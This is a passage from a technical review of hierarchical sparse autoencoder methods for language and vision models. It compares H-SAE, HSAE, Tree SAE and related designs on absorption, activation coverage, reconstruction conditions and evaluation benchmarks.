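| English–German | 9.4 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French–Spanish | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French–German | 7.3 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish–German | 7.5 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The last two columns convert the differences into the average number of latents, out of eight, that the two languages share. In the H-SAE, they share 0.7 to 0.9 more. The improvement is modest but appears in all six pairs, and it is what one would expect if parent latents captured meaning and sub-latents captured the details of each language.

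In both dictionaries, English shares fewer latents with the other languages than they share with each other. For example, French has more latents in common with German than with English. One possible reason is that English made up half of the training data, which would favor latents specific to English.

Neither test measures whether the sub-latents are specific cases of their parents. An architecture that made the top-level latents more general would do well on both, even if the sub-latents were arbitrary.

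### The evidence for semantic hierarchy

The claim that the H-SAE learns semantic hierarchy rests on displayed examples. One of the clearest is a parent latent for question words, with sub-latents for "What", "Where" and "Who". Muchane and colleagues released a notebook with hundreds more, but they don't report what share of the parent-child links make sense.

The architecture partly explains why the examples look convincing. Activation coverage is 100% for every link because a sub-latent can't fire without its parent. For the same reason, the texts people use to name a sub-latent all come from cases where the parent is active, so they will nearly always look like special cases of the parent's topic. If one divided the texts of an airport latent among 16 sub-latents at random, every sub-latent would still be about airports.

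The examples show that sub-latents can pick out recognizable subgroups, since a random division would not produce a sub-latent that fires only on US airports. It's harder to tell whether those subgroups belong beneath their parents. One test would be to move sub-latents to other parents, retrain their strengths and measure how much worse reconstruction gets. Another would be to ask people who don't know the true links to match sub-latents to parents, using descriptions that leave out the parent's topic.

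Two examples compare how the H-SAE and a flat SAE describe the same token. In the first, the token is part of the name of the Smurfs' creator. The H-SAE uses a parent for words that sound like "pay", a sub-latent for "Pey" under it, and a second parent for comic books. The flat SAE uses latents for words ending in "ey" and for "Pe" words, but none of its 32 active latents represents comic books. In the second example, the H-SAE has a sub-latent for the ratings agency Nielsen under a parent for ratings, while the flat SAE has only a general latent for media ratings. In both examples, the flat SAE has only as many latents as the H-SAE has parents, which is one seventeenth of the H-SAE's total. A flat SAE of the same total size might well have a latent for Nielsen too. In the Smurfs example, the parent and sub-latent are related by sound and spelling, and the meaning comes from the second parent.

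### The study of unembeddings

Muchane and colleagues trained small H-SAEs on the 186,032 Gemma 2-2B unembedding vectors that remained after they discarded rare and meaningless tokens. Each H-SAE had 2,048 parents with 32 sub-latents per parent, and five parents were active at a time.

Most of the selected sub-latents were barely active. For "Queen", the strongest parent in one version was a latent for "king", with a strength of 0.53, while its selected sub-latent, for crowns, was close to zero. The H-SAE must select one sub-latent for every active parent, even if none of them fits. Counting every selected latent as active would therefore include many links that contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction.

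Muchane and colleagues see it as a good sign that sub-latents become strong when they are relevant. Two of their three examples involve the token "python". In the first, the parent fires most strongly on variants of "pit" and the sub-latent on variants of "python", so the two are again linked by spelling. In the second, the parent fires on software terms such as "TextBox" and "mongodb", and the sub-latent on programming languages such as JavaScript and Kotlin. The token "python" fits this second link well, though a programming language is not a kind of text box or database.

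They used the same setup for their ablations. Removing the orthogonality penalty, the L1 penalty or both made no obvious difference to the latents they inspected. They kept both anyway, the first to prevent dead latents and the second to weaken meaningless activations. They judged this by eye, on a handful of words they had picked to show a variety of latents. The ablations therefore can't rule out moderate effects, and they don't test the components that matter most for the hierarchy, such as gating and the parents-only error.

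Removing whitening did matter, as it left the latents with no coherent meaning. This fits Park and colleagues' theory, in which the right angles between parents and refinements appear only after whitening. But the main experiments on layer 20 measured error with ordinary distances. Muchane and colleagues suggest that a different measure of distance could greatly improve interpretability, so the published H-SAE may not be the best version of the idea.

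### Later tests and a deeper version

Later work on language models has not always included the H-SAE as a baseline. *Tree SAE*, for example, compares its design with Matryoshka, matching pursuit and TopK SAEs.

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces the most direct extension, the HiSAE. It has 4,096 parents, 32 of them active, and each parent has 512 sub-latents. Up to 16 of a parent's sub-latents can be active at once, so a text about corgis and poodles could activate sub-latents for both instead of just one. Each sub-dictionary takes the whole input rather than a small subspace, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

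Hill and colleagues applied the HiSAE to an image classifier rather than a language model. They first trained the classifier to recognize labelled concepts such as "contains fruit", then used the HiSAE to divide each concept's internal representation into finer ones. The top level of the hierarchy is therefore supervised, and the HiSAE discovers the two levels beneath it without labels. In principle, one could keep attaching dictionaries to the sub-latents to any depth, but they tested only these two levels.

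Unlike the original, their experiment has a known hierarchy to check against. They generated images of kitchens in which fruit and vegetables came in several varieties, such as red and green apples, and withheld the labels for both the ingredients and the varieties. They matched the discovered concepts to the withheld labels and measured how well a classifier trained on those concepts could predict the labels. The score is the chance that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. It averaged 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, and most varieties had a match in every run.

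These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Hill and colleagues left out any concept whose best match scored 0.7 or less. The test is also small, with 13 varieties of three ingredients. The HiSAE is barely sparse, since it can activate up to 544 latents at once, while the classifier represents each concept with only 16 numbers. The result shows that gated dictionaries can recover two levels of a simple hierarchy when labels supply the level above. This is easier than finding "dog" and "corgi" in the activations of a language model.

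## Trees learned together with the dictionary

The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues gives every parent the same number of sub-latents, and a sub-latent can never move to a different parent. Two methods from 2026 drop both restrictions and revise the links between parents and children during training. The HSAE of Luo and colleagues, which shares little with the H-SAE besides its name, trains several SAEs of different sizes and links the latents of each to those of the next. *Tree SAE*, by Cao, Nhat and colleagues (May 2026, revised October), arranges the latents of a single dictionary in a tree.

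### Four dictionaries and the links between them

The HSAE uses feature splitting. If general latents give way to specific ones as a dictionary grows, a small dictionary should contain many of the parents and a large one many of their children. Luo and colleagues therefore train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each reconstructs the whole activation vector by itself, with about 50 latents active. A latent outside the smallest SAE can have one parent, which must be in the next smaller SAE.

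A constraint loss links the four levels. It penalizes the difference between what a parent latent adds to its own SAE's reconstruction and what its children together add to theirs. If a "dog" latent has children for "corgi" and "poodle", their contributions should add up to that of "dog".

Training also makes random substitutions, in which the children's contributions replace their parent's:

$$\text{contribution used} = \begin{cases} \sum_c h_c d_c & \text{with probability } r \\ h_p d_p & \text{with probability } 1 - r \end{cases}$$

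Here $h_p d_p$ is the parent's strength times its direction, and the sum runs over its children. The reconstruction error then depends partly on how well the children can replace their parent. Luo and colleagues set $r$ to 5%, but their printed formula swaps the two cases and would keep the parent only 5% of the time, which must be a mistake. They also write that the method would train independent SAEs if $r$ and the constraint loss weight were both zero, which is true only if $r$ is the chance of substitution.

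The method updates the links every 5,000 training steps. It compares each latent's encoder weights with those of the possible parents, links the latent to a similar parent, and leaves the 20% of latents with the weakest matches without one. Comparing decoder directions or how often latents fire together gave almost the same results.

One of the resulting trees starts with a latent for time in general. A latent for daily times and one for longer periods such as weeks and months sit beneath it. The daily latent has three children: one for "today" and "tonight", one for the word "day", and one for parts of the day such as "morning" and "pm".

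### How well the levels agree

To measure agreement between levels, Luo and colleagues predict that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. They then count the latents for which this prediction is wrong, which is called the Hamming distance. Their baseline is four SAEs of the same sizes, trained separately and linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. With about 50 active latents at each level, the results were as follows:

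| Activations | Coverage: HSAE | Coverage: separate SAEs | Hamming distance: HSAE | Hamming distance: separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 23.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B, layer 13 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 2-2B, layer 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 28.7 | 46.4 |

The separate SAEs already have average coverage of about two-thirds on Gemma, so most of the agreement comes from ordinary feature splitting. Training the levels together adds roughly ten percentage points.

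Removing the constraint loss raised the distance at layer 13 from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing random substitution raised it by only 0.9. Luo and colleagues call both mechanisms essential, but these results suggest that one could leave out random substitution and lose very little.

The Qwen result is much weaker than the others. In Qwen, a child fired without its parent about 65% of the time, so most of these links would fail any reasonable coverage threshold. Luo and colleagues conclude that the method's success doesn't depend on the model, which holds for the improvement over separate SAEs but not for the quality of the tree. The Hamming distance doesn't reveal this problem, perhaps because it depends mostly on latents that fire often, while average coverage counts every link equally. Both methods explained 98.8% of the variance in Qwen's activations, compared with about 71% at layer 13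 of Gemma. A few very strong directions may dominate the Qwen activations, in which case reconstructing the rest accurately would do little to reduce the training loss.

Luo and colleagues also varied the shape of the tree. The distance was 22.8 when each parent could have at most two children, 24.0 when every latent had to have a parent, and 24.2 when the links stayed fixed after an early stage of training. They take the 22.8 as a sign that language models naturally divide concepts into more than two parts, but a difference of 1.5 is weak evidence for that. Each SAE has only twice as many latents as the one before it, and a fifth of them have no parent, so the average parent has 1.6 children regardless of the activations. A "dog" latent in this tree could have a child for every breed only if many other latents had none.

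As another sign of hierarchy, they report that the activation vectors that trigger sibling latents form clusters. But the method links latents with similar encoders, so siblings will also tend to have similar encoders and fire on similar vectors. We would expect some clustering even if the model had no hierarchy.

### Absorption and the other benchmarks

Each level of the HSAE is itself an SAE, so Luo and colleagues could run the SAEBench tests on it. The table compares two levels with ordinary SAEs of the same size. The absorption row shows one minus the usual score, so higher is better in every row.

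| Test | 4,096 latents: HSAE | 4,096 latents: ordinary | 16,384 latents: HSAE | 16,384 latents: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from absorption | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.814 | 0.829 | 0.869 | 0.861 |
| Changing one attribute without others (RAVEL) | 0.582 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.661 |
| Removing a misleading cue (SCR) | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.324 | 0.338 |
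| Sparse probing | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.873 | 0.855 |

The HSAE does worse in four of the five comparisons at the smaller size and two at the larger one. Most differences are small, and Chanin's study of SAE benchmarks suggests that many of these tests can't reliably detect differences between similar SAEs. The exception is absorption at 16,384 latents, which the HSAE halves from 0.156 to 0.078. Reconstruction is about the same for both.

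It isn't obvious why absorption should fall at this level, since the constraint loss links latents in different SAEs, while the test involves a general latent and a specific one in the same SAE. The constraint may preserve the smaller SAEs' general latents in the larger ones. Suppose the SAE with 8,192 latents has a "starts with S" latent with a single child. Training the child to match its parent's contribution would push it to keep firing on "short", even if the larger SAE also has a latent for that word.

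### A language model as judge

Luo and colleagues asked Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba, to judge whether parent and child latents are related in meaning, which coverage and Hamming distance don't test. They picked 5,000 parent-child pairs at random and collected 15 texts for each latent, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled in proportion to activation strength. The prompt defined a parent-child relationship as one where the child's concept is a subset or a more specific version of the parent's. Qwen3-Max answered yes or no for each pair and rated its confidence. It accepted links from the HSAE more often than links between separately trained SAEs.

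This is the best evidence for the HSAE's links, because the training doesn't optimize for it directly. But the prompt labels the two latents "Neuron A" and "Neuron B" and asks only whether one is the parent of the other, so a link that put "corgi" above "dog" would pass. Two near-duplicates might also pass, and with 1.6 children per parent, the tree could contain many of them. A control with randomly paired latents would help show how readily the judge accepts a link.

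### Where activation coverage fails

Cao and colleagues begin by criticizing activation coverage, the share of a child's inputs on which the parent is also active. They agree that a true parent should have high coverage, but they give examples of latents that have high coverage and are unrelated to their supposed children.

One of their examples is a latent that fires on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Coverage gives it three children. Two of them fire on special cases of the same contexts, but the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is also weakly active on those words, and coverage counts all activations above zero equally.

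Another example is a latent that fires on 20% of all tokens and has no recognizable meaning. Its direction is close to the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Most of the interpretable latents that Cao and colleagues examined beneath it fire only when it does. Dividing coverage by the parent's overall firing rate would not necessarily remove these links. Peng and colleagues require a ratio of at least five, and a parent that fires on 20% of tokens has a ratio of exactly five when its coverage is perfect.

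Both examples come from Tree SAEs, in which a child can't fire without its assigned parent, so even a bad assignment would have perfect coverage. This makes them weaker evidence about coverage in general. However, Cao and colleagues also found an unrelated pair with coverage of about 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no such rule. In their example from an ordinary TopK SAE, all five children with high coverage were related to their parent.

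### The reconstruction condition

Their remedy is a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. Both the parent and the child should help to reconstruct the child's concept, so both directions should point partly towards that concept's true direction in the model. The score for a pair is

$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_p,\; d_c^* \cdot d_c\big)$$

where $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the directions of the parent and child latents and $d_c^*$ is the true direction of the child's concept. Cao and colleagues estimate $d_c^*$ by training a linear probe to tell the tokens that activate the child from all other tokens.

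In the earlier worked example of absorption, "dog" and "corgi" have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$, and a text about corgis has the vector $p + c$. If the true direction of the corgi concept is $p + c$, scaled to length 1, three possible pairs score as follows:

| Parent latent | Child latent's direction | Parent's part | Child's part | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | $c$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |
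| "Dog", with absorption | $p + c$ | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Unrelated latent, active on every corgi text | $c$ | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 100% |

The condition rejects the unrelated parent that coverage would accept but, unlike coverage, doesn't detect absorption. In the real data, it gave the link from time to politics a much lower score than the time latent's other two links. The latent that fires on 20% of tokens scored even lower, and thousands of other latents were closer than it was to each supposed child's concept.

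Cao and colleagues also give an example in which the reconstruction condition would fail without coverage. One of the time latent's real children fires on "Monday", but the probe for "Monday" is closer to a latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", than to the time latent. The prefix latent would be the better parent by direction alone, but it doesn't fire on the right tokens.

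With this method, the probe may not find the direction that the condition needs. In the worked example, the amount of $c$ in a vector is enough to separate corgi texts from everything else, including other dog texts. The ideal probe would therefore point along $c$ alone and give "dog", the correct parent, a score of zero. Subtracting the average of all other vectors from the average corgi vector would instead give a direction on which "dog" scores 0.61. Noise in real activations should push a trained probe towards this second direction, but how far depends on the noise and the training method. The child's encoder has a similar problem. Cao and colleagues prove that it tends to be at right angles to the parent's direction, so they don't use it to estimate the true direction.

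### Gates and a cumulative loss

The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. Its latents are arranged in two or four levels, and each latent below the first level has an assigned parent, which can be at any earlier level. A latent can also be attached directly to the root, an imaginary parent that is always active. As in the H-SAE, a gate keeps a latent inactive unless its parent is active, which ensures coverage.

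To meet the reconstruction condition, training uses a cumulative loss, which is essentially the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE with the tree's levels in place of the nested sizes. The main difference between the two designs is therefore the gated tree.

Cao and colleagues argue that the cumulative loss guarantees a parent that points towards its child's concept. Their proof covers one parent, one child and a single target direction. In that setting, the loss reaches zero only if the parent matches the target by itself and the child adds nothing. The proof lists this as a possible outcome, but such a pair fails the reconstruction condition. So the proof rules out an unrelated parent but doesn't guarantee a useful child. A real parent has several children and can't match them all, which leaves each child something to add. But a parent can then fit most of its children well and one of them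 badly, as the time latent does.

### Moving unused latents

Gating makes latents more likely to go dead, meaning they stop firing altogether. A child of a rarely active parent has few chances to fire and therefore to learn. The Tree SAE addresses this by moving dead children to other parents during training.

To decide how many children each parent should have, the method adds up the training loss on all the inputs where that parent is active. A high total means that the parent fires often or that the reconstructions are poor when it does, and either is a reason to give it more children. The method then assigns children one at a time, always to the parent that would have the most loss per child after the addition. If three parents have totals of 12, 6 and 3 and there are seven children, the parents get four, two and one, which gives each parent a loss of 3 per child. The method moves only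 latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens, and a latent that fires less than once in 50,000 tokens can't become a parent.

The Tree SAE puts an unused latent under a parent without comparing their meanings and relies on training to turn it into a useful special case, whereas the HSAE links latents that are already similar. About halfway through training, the Tree SAE also attaches the remaining dead latents to the root so that they can fire freely. These latents are outside the hierarchy and can still absorb general concepts, as extra parents can in the H-SAE.

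In a test with four levels, moving the latents brought the share of dead ones close to zero at every level. Without it, 8% were dead at one level. The test also applied an auxiliary loss, which revives dead latents, at every level. The main experiments used this loss only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Cao and colleagues report more dead latents than in other SAEs and list them among the method's limitations. They suspect that a better way of assigning children won't solve the problem, and suggest replacing the strict gate with a softer one.

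### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiments used dictionaries of 24,576 latents, trained on layer 5 activations of GPT-2 small for 500 million tokens, with L0 values from 32 to 80. Cao and colleagues compared the Tree SAE with TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs.

To score the hierarchies, they picked 100 parents at random from the half of the latents that fire most often and found up to five children for each. They trained a probe for every child and ranked all the latents by how closely they matched the probe's direction. A pair counted as hierarchical if the parent and child were both in the top five. In the SAEs without a tree, they found the children with masked cosine similarity. They used the best of four versions they had tried on Tree SAEs, which ignores how strongly latents fire and is close to plain coverage. The version that Bussmann and colleagues used to draw their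 trees did worst.

The Tree SAE had substantially more hierarchical pairs than the others, even when Cao and colleagues ignored its tree and searched for pairs with masked cosine similarity. Following the tree's own links gave only a slightly higher rate, so most of the advantage comes from the latents the Tree SAE learns, and little comes from knowing which parent it assigned to each latent.

On other measures, the Tree SAE is close to the Matryoshka SAE:

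- Absorption and splitting were about equally low in both, and lower than in the TopK SAE. With about 6,000 latents, the Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE, and with about 49,000 they were similar.
- The Tree SAE's latents were slightly more similar to one another, which may mean more feature composition.
- Automated interpretability scores were about the same.
- The Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than both the Matryoshka and the TopK SAE.

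The last result is surprising because, as with the H-SAE, the best flat dictionary of the same size should do at least as well. The gates may help the encoder choose better latents, or training may find worse solutions without them. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting, even though it had perfectly recovered an artificial hierarchy in Costa and colleagues' experiments.

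Most of the active latents are near the top of the tree. In the four-level version with an L0 of 32, about 21 are at the first level and about two are at the fourth, which has 10,752 latents. Siblings fire together less than 3% of the time, so they cover different cases.

The displayed trees mix different kinds of relations, as in other dictionaries. One parent fires on adjectives that come before a noun, and its children fire on particular kinds of adjective, such as "subsequent" and "various". This link is correct, but it is about grammar. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tree's pairs still violate the reconstruction condition. The link from time to politics comes from a Tree SAE, so their training doesn't reliably prevent the kind of failure they set out to fix.

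### Two ideas of a parent

In the HSAE, a parent is a summary that its children can replace. In the Tree SAE, it is a component to which they add. Here is a made-up example with three perpendicular directions, for what dogs have in common, what is special to corgis and what is special to poodles. Texts about corgis have the vector (2, 1.2, 0) and texts about poodles have (2, 0, 1.2). They are equally common, and each level can use one latent per text. Leaving aside the small pull of the HSAE's constraint loss, the best contributions are:

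| Design | Parent | "Corgi" child | "Poodle" child | How it reconstructs a corgi text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSAE | (2, 0.6, 0.6) | (2, 1.2, 0) | (2, 0, 1.2) | Parent or child, each in its own SAE |
| Tree SAE | (2, 0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, −0.6) | (0, −0.6, 0.6) | Parent plus child |

Both designs have the same parent, but their children differ greatly. The parent includes a little of each breed because it has to reconstruct the texts alone. This hedging also affects Matryoshka SAEs. The HSAE's "corgi" latent contains everything about corgis, including what they share with other dogs, whereas the Tree SAE's "corgi" latent contains only the correction to its parent, which in this example is "corgi and not poodle". Adding the Tree SAE latent's direction to a model's activations would not make a text more about dogs. Consistent with this, the average absolute cosine between parents and children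 with perfect coverage in a Tree SAE was only 0.044.

Neither design suits every concept. The HSAE's parent can't equal the "corgi" child on one text and the "poodle" child on another, so the constraint loss can reach zero only if the two children become alike. This may be why Luo and colleagues found that too much weight on the constraint made reconstruction worse. A text about a dog of no particular breed is also awkward for the HSAE, because the parent fires and none of its children should. The Tree SAE's parent can fire alone, but its "corgi" latent can't fire in a text where "dog" isn't active.

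Both designs allow each latent only one parent, but links found after training often give a latent several parents. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes learning graphs of mixed shape instead.

### Scores that follow the training objective

As Grandien and colleagues point out, researchers have not agreed on what conditions a meaningful hierarchy should satisfy, so each new method comes with its own test. Luo and colleagues train parents to match the sum of their children, then measure whether a parent fires when its children do. They compare against separately trained SAEs, which lack that training objective. Cao and colleagues choose a loss because it should produce pairs that meet the reconstruction condition, then count the pairs that do. Their comparison is somewhat fairer because the Matryoshka SAE they compare against has nearly the same loss, though it still scores lower.

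These tests show that the training works as intended, but they can't show which kind of tree is closer to how the language model organizes concepts. A more informative comparison would swap the tests, using the language model judge to rate links from the Tree SAE and the probes to test links from the HSAE.

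## How learned hierarchies are evaluated

Grandien and colleagues wanted a standard for judging learned hierarchies regardless of how they were trained. They drew up seven requirements, partly from older research on taxonomies and semantic networks, and defined a score for each that needs no labels. They then scored six kinds of SAE but used image data alone, so the results are only indirect evidence about language.

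### Seven requirements

In the table, $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the strengths of a parent latent and one of its children on an input.

| Requirement | What should hold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A latent fires on inputs that resemble one another | Monosemanticity score $s_m$, defined below |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child's $s_m$ is higher than the parent's |
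| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent resemble one another | Average cosine similarity between the children's typical inputs |
| Activation implication | The parent fires whenever the child does | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$, the same as activation coverage |
| Activation dominance | The parent is at least as strong as the child | $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid \text{both active})$ |
| Frequent refinement | When the parent fires, at least one child usually does too | $P(\text{some child active} \mid \text{parent active})$ |
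| Conditional correlation | The parent is stronger when its children are stronger | Rank correlation between $a_p$ and the strongest child, over inputs with an active child |

The monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of inputs, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on both:

$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)\,\mathrm{sim}\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_f(x_i)\,\tilde a_f(x_j)}$$

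Here $\tilde a_f(x)$ is the latent's strength rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $e(x)$ is the image's embedding, and sim is cosine similarity. A "dog" latent fires on pictures of every breed, and these resemble one another less than pictures of corgis do, so "dog" should score lower than "corgi". The abstractness score uses this difference to identify the more general latent.

A low score is meant to indicate an abstract latent, but a latent that fires on unrelated pictures also scores low, so a meaningless latent counts as a very abstract one. Grandien and colleagues checked the abstractness score on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes come from WordNet. They treated each category as a latent that fires on exactly its own pictures. The child scored higher than its parent on 94% of the parent-child links. The score therefore works well for real categories, but this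 check included no incoherent ones.

Sibling similarity is hard to compare between dictionaries because the average similarity between latents varies. A child's typical input is the average embedding of the 20 images that activate it most strongly. On CLIP, the average similarity between any two latents is 0.61 in an ordinary SAE and 0.85 in the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues. Siblings with a similarity of 0.8 would therefore be well above average in the first and slightly below average in the second. Near-duplicate siblings would have a similarity of almost 1.

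### The co-activation scores on ten pictures

The other four scores depend on how parents and children fire together. Here are made-up strengths for a "dog" latent and its two children:

| Picture | "Dog" | "Corgi" | "Poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
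| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | "Dog" fires on 4 of 4 corgi pictures and 3 of 3 poodle pictures | 100% |
| Frequent refinement | A child fires on 7 of the 9 pictures that activate "dog" | 78% |
| Activation dominance | "Dog" is at least as strong on 2 of 4 corgi pictures and 1 of 3 poodle pictures | 42% |
| Conditional correlation | Ranks of "dog" and the stronger child on pictures 1 to 7 | −0.93 |

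This hierarchy does well on the first two scores, and activation coverage alone would make it look perfect. But it does badly on the last two. Random strengths would give a dominance of about 50%, and "dog" gets weaker as the breed gets stronger.

The scores also affect one another. Suppose the SAE set "dog" to zero whenever its strength was below 4. Coverage would fall to 75% for corgis and 67% for poodles, but average dominance would rise from 42% to 58%, because the average would exclude two of the pictures with the lowest dominance. High dominance is therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy unless implication is also high.

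### Six kinds of SAE on images

Grandien and colleagues compared an ordinary TopK SAE with five designs that impose structure: the Matryoshka SAE that nests dictionary sizes, the version that nests the number of active latents, Li and Ren's grouped penalty, matching pursuit, and the H-SAE. Each had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active on each input. They trained the SAEs on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, and on activations from layer 26 of Gemma 4 E2B, which received the images without text.

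The H-SAE has a built-in tree. For the others, they linked latents by weighted coverage with a threshold of 0.9, a method they took from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026). For CLIP and DINOv2, they built the graphs from 500,000 images and scored them on another 500,000. The results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, were as follows:

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Links | Maximum depth | Latents at the third level or below |
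|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Grouped penalty | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |

Nearly all of these hierarchies have two levels, with a few stray latents beneath. The exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, which reached a depth of five or six on CLIP and a similar depth on the other two models. This is surprising because nothing in its loss reserves latents for general concepts. The likely reason is that it trains at eight levels of sparsity, from 64 active latents to all 6,144, so absorption reduces its loss less than it would for an SAE always limited to 64.

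Much of that depth may be repetition, though. Latents at the second level were clearly more specific than those at the first, but specificity changed little further down. Grandien and colleagues also measured how often two siblings fire together, as a share of the inputs on which either fires. About 1,700 latents, roughly half of the graph, had a sibling for which this share was above 50%. A chain of five such latents could be one concept learned several times with slightly different thresholds.

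The ordinary SAE scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so a dictionary with no built-in hierarchy already contains sensible groups. It scored badly on dominance, refinement and correlation. The grouped penalty was no better and often slightly worse. Nested dictionary sizes improved the co-activation scores, but the latents in that graph were mostly broad, and the abstractness score was close to the 50% expected by chance. The SAE with nested sparsity had the best combination of scores.

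Activation implication can't distinguish between these methods, because the 0.9 threshold guarantees every graph built this way a high score. The threshold also removes the worst cases before scoring. For the ordinary SAE, two-thirds of the latents never entered the graph, and some of them may be parents that lost their links through absorption. Grandien and colleagues tried other thresholds, which changed the size of the graphs but not the ranking of the methods.

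Matching pursuit produced no graph on CLIP because its latents rarely fire together. When Grandien and colleagues linked the latents by masked cosine similarity instead, they got a graph of 504 latents. Parents were active on only 12% of the inputs that activated their children, but when both fired, the parent was stronger 94% of the time. The abstractness score was 3%, so the parents' high dominance is not evidence of a good hierarchy.

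The H-SAE had the most consistent firing, but its architecture guarantees high implication and refinement whatever it has learned. Its abstractness score was near zero, far below chance, which means that almost every parent fired on images that were more alike than those its children fired on. In one example, the parent fires on pictures of the environment and pollution, and its children have no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the quality of the children, many of which don't stand for any concept.

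It isn't clear whether this failure also occurs with text. This H-SAE had only 361 parents, and the examples Muchane and colleagues show from their own H-SAE are more coherent. Five parents are active for the token "Bayesian". One fires on mathematical terms such as "Jacobian" and "Dirichlet", and its sub-latent fires on words like "oscillatory", but the strength of that sub-latent is only 0.0001. The only sub-latent with a substantial strength, 0.11, belongs to a parent for the letters "Ba" and fires on "bays" and "Bayesian".

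### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues call it "soft absorption" when the parent still fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger, as "dog" does in the ten pictures. They call the ordinary kind, in which the parent doesn't fire, "hard absorption". Activation coverage can't detect soft absorption, which resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in toy SAEs.

The arithmetic of absorption explains how this can happen. If the parent's encoder subtracts part of the child's direction, the parent's strength is

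$$h_{\text{dog}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{\text{dog}} - \delta\, z_{\text{corgi}})$$

where $z$ is the strength of the feature in the model. With $\delta = 0.5$ and "dog" at strength 2, the latent's strength is 1.5 when "corgi" is at 1, and 0.5 when "corgi" is at 3. At 4, the latent is silent and the absorption is hard. A TopK SAE gains nothing from merely weakening a parent, which still takes up one of the 64 places. But a linear encoder can't silence "dog" on strong corgis without also weakening it on moderate ones, so soft absorption is probably a side effect of hard absorption.

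The average correlation between parents and children was above zero for every SAE. But each SAE also had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation, including the Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce hard absorption. A low positive correlation could mean that the model's features vary independently, so the evidence of absorption comes from the negative correlations.

Even those cases have possible explanations other than absorption. Sometimes the model itself may have weaker evidence for the parent, as with a chicken and its egg. Grandien and colleagues also normalized the embeddings before training. If that gave every vector about the same length, a stronger "corgi" component would limit the size of the "dog" component even without absorption. Testing the encoder on vectors with a fixed amount of "dog" and a varying amount of "corgi" would distinguish between these explanations.

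Grandien and colleagues suggest relaxing the sparsity constraint, because a less sparse SAE with consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without them. Consistency matters more for turning a concept up or down in the model, which requires accurate activation strengths, than for browsing a dictionary, where a weakly firing parent is tolerable.

### WordNet and ImageNet

The seven scores measure whether a hierarchy is consistent, and a consistent hierarchy can still be wrong. Comparing it with a taxonomy that people have already drawn up is the obvious check. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on each of DINOv2's 40 layers and compared the latents with ImageNet's hierarchy. They used two measures:

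- **Lowest common hypernym height.** Find the smallest WordNet category that contains every class on which the latent fires, and count the average number of steps from those classes up to it.
- **Ontological coverage.** Divide the number of classes on which the latent fires by the number of ImageNet classes in that category.

At layer 24, one latent fired on 7 of the 59 bird classes, a coverage of 12%. Ninety latents at layer 36 fired on more than one class and had a coverage of 100%. They matched categories such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

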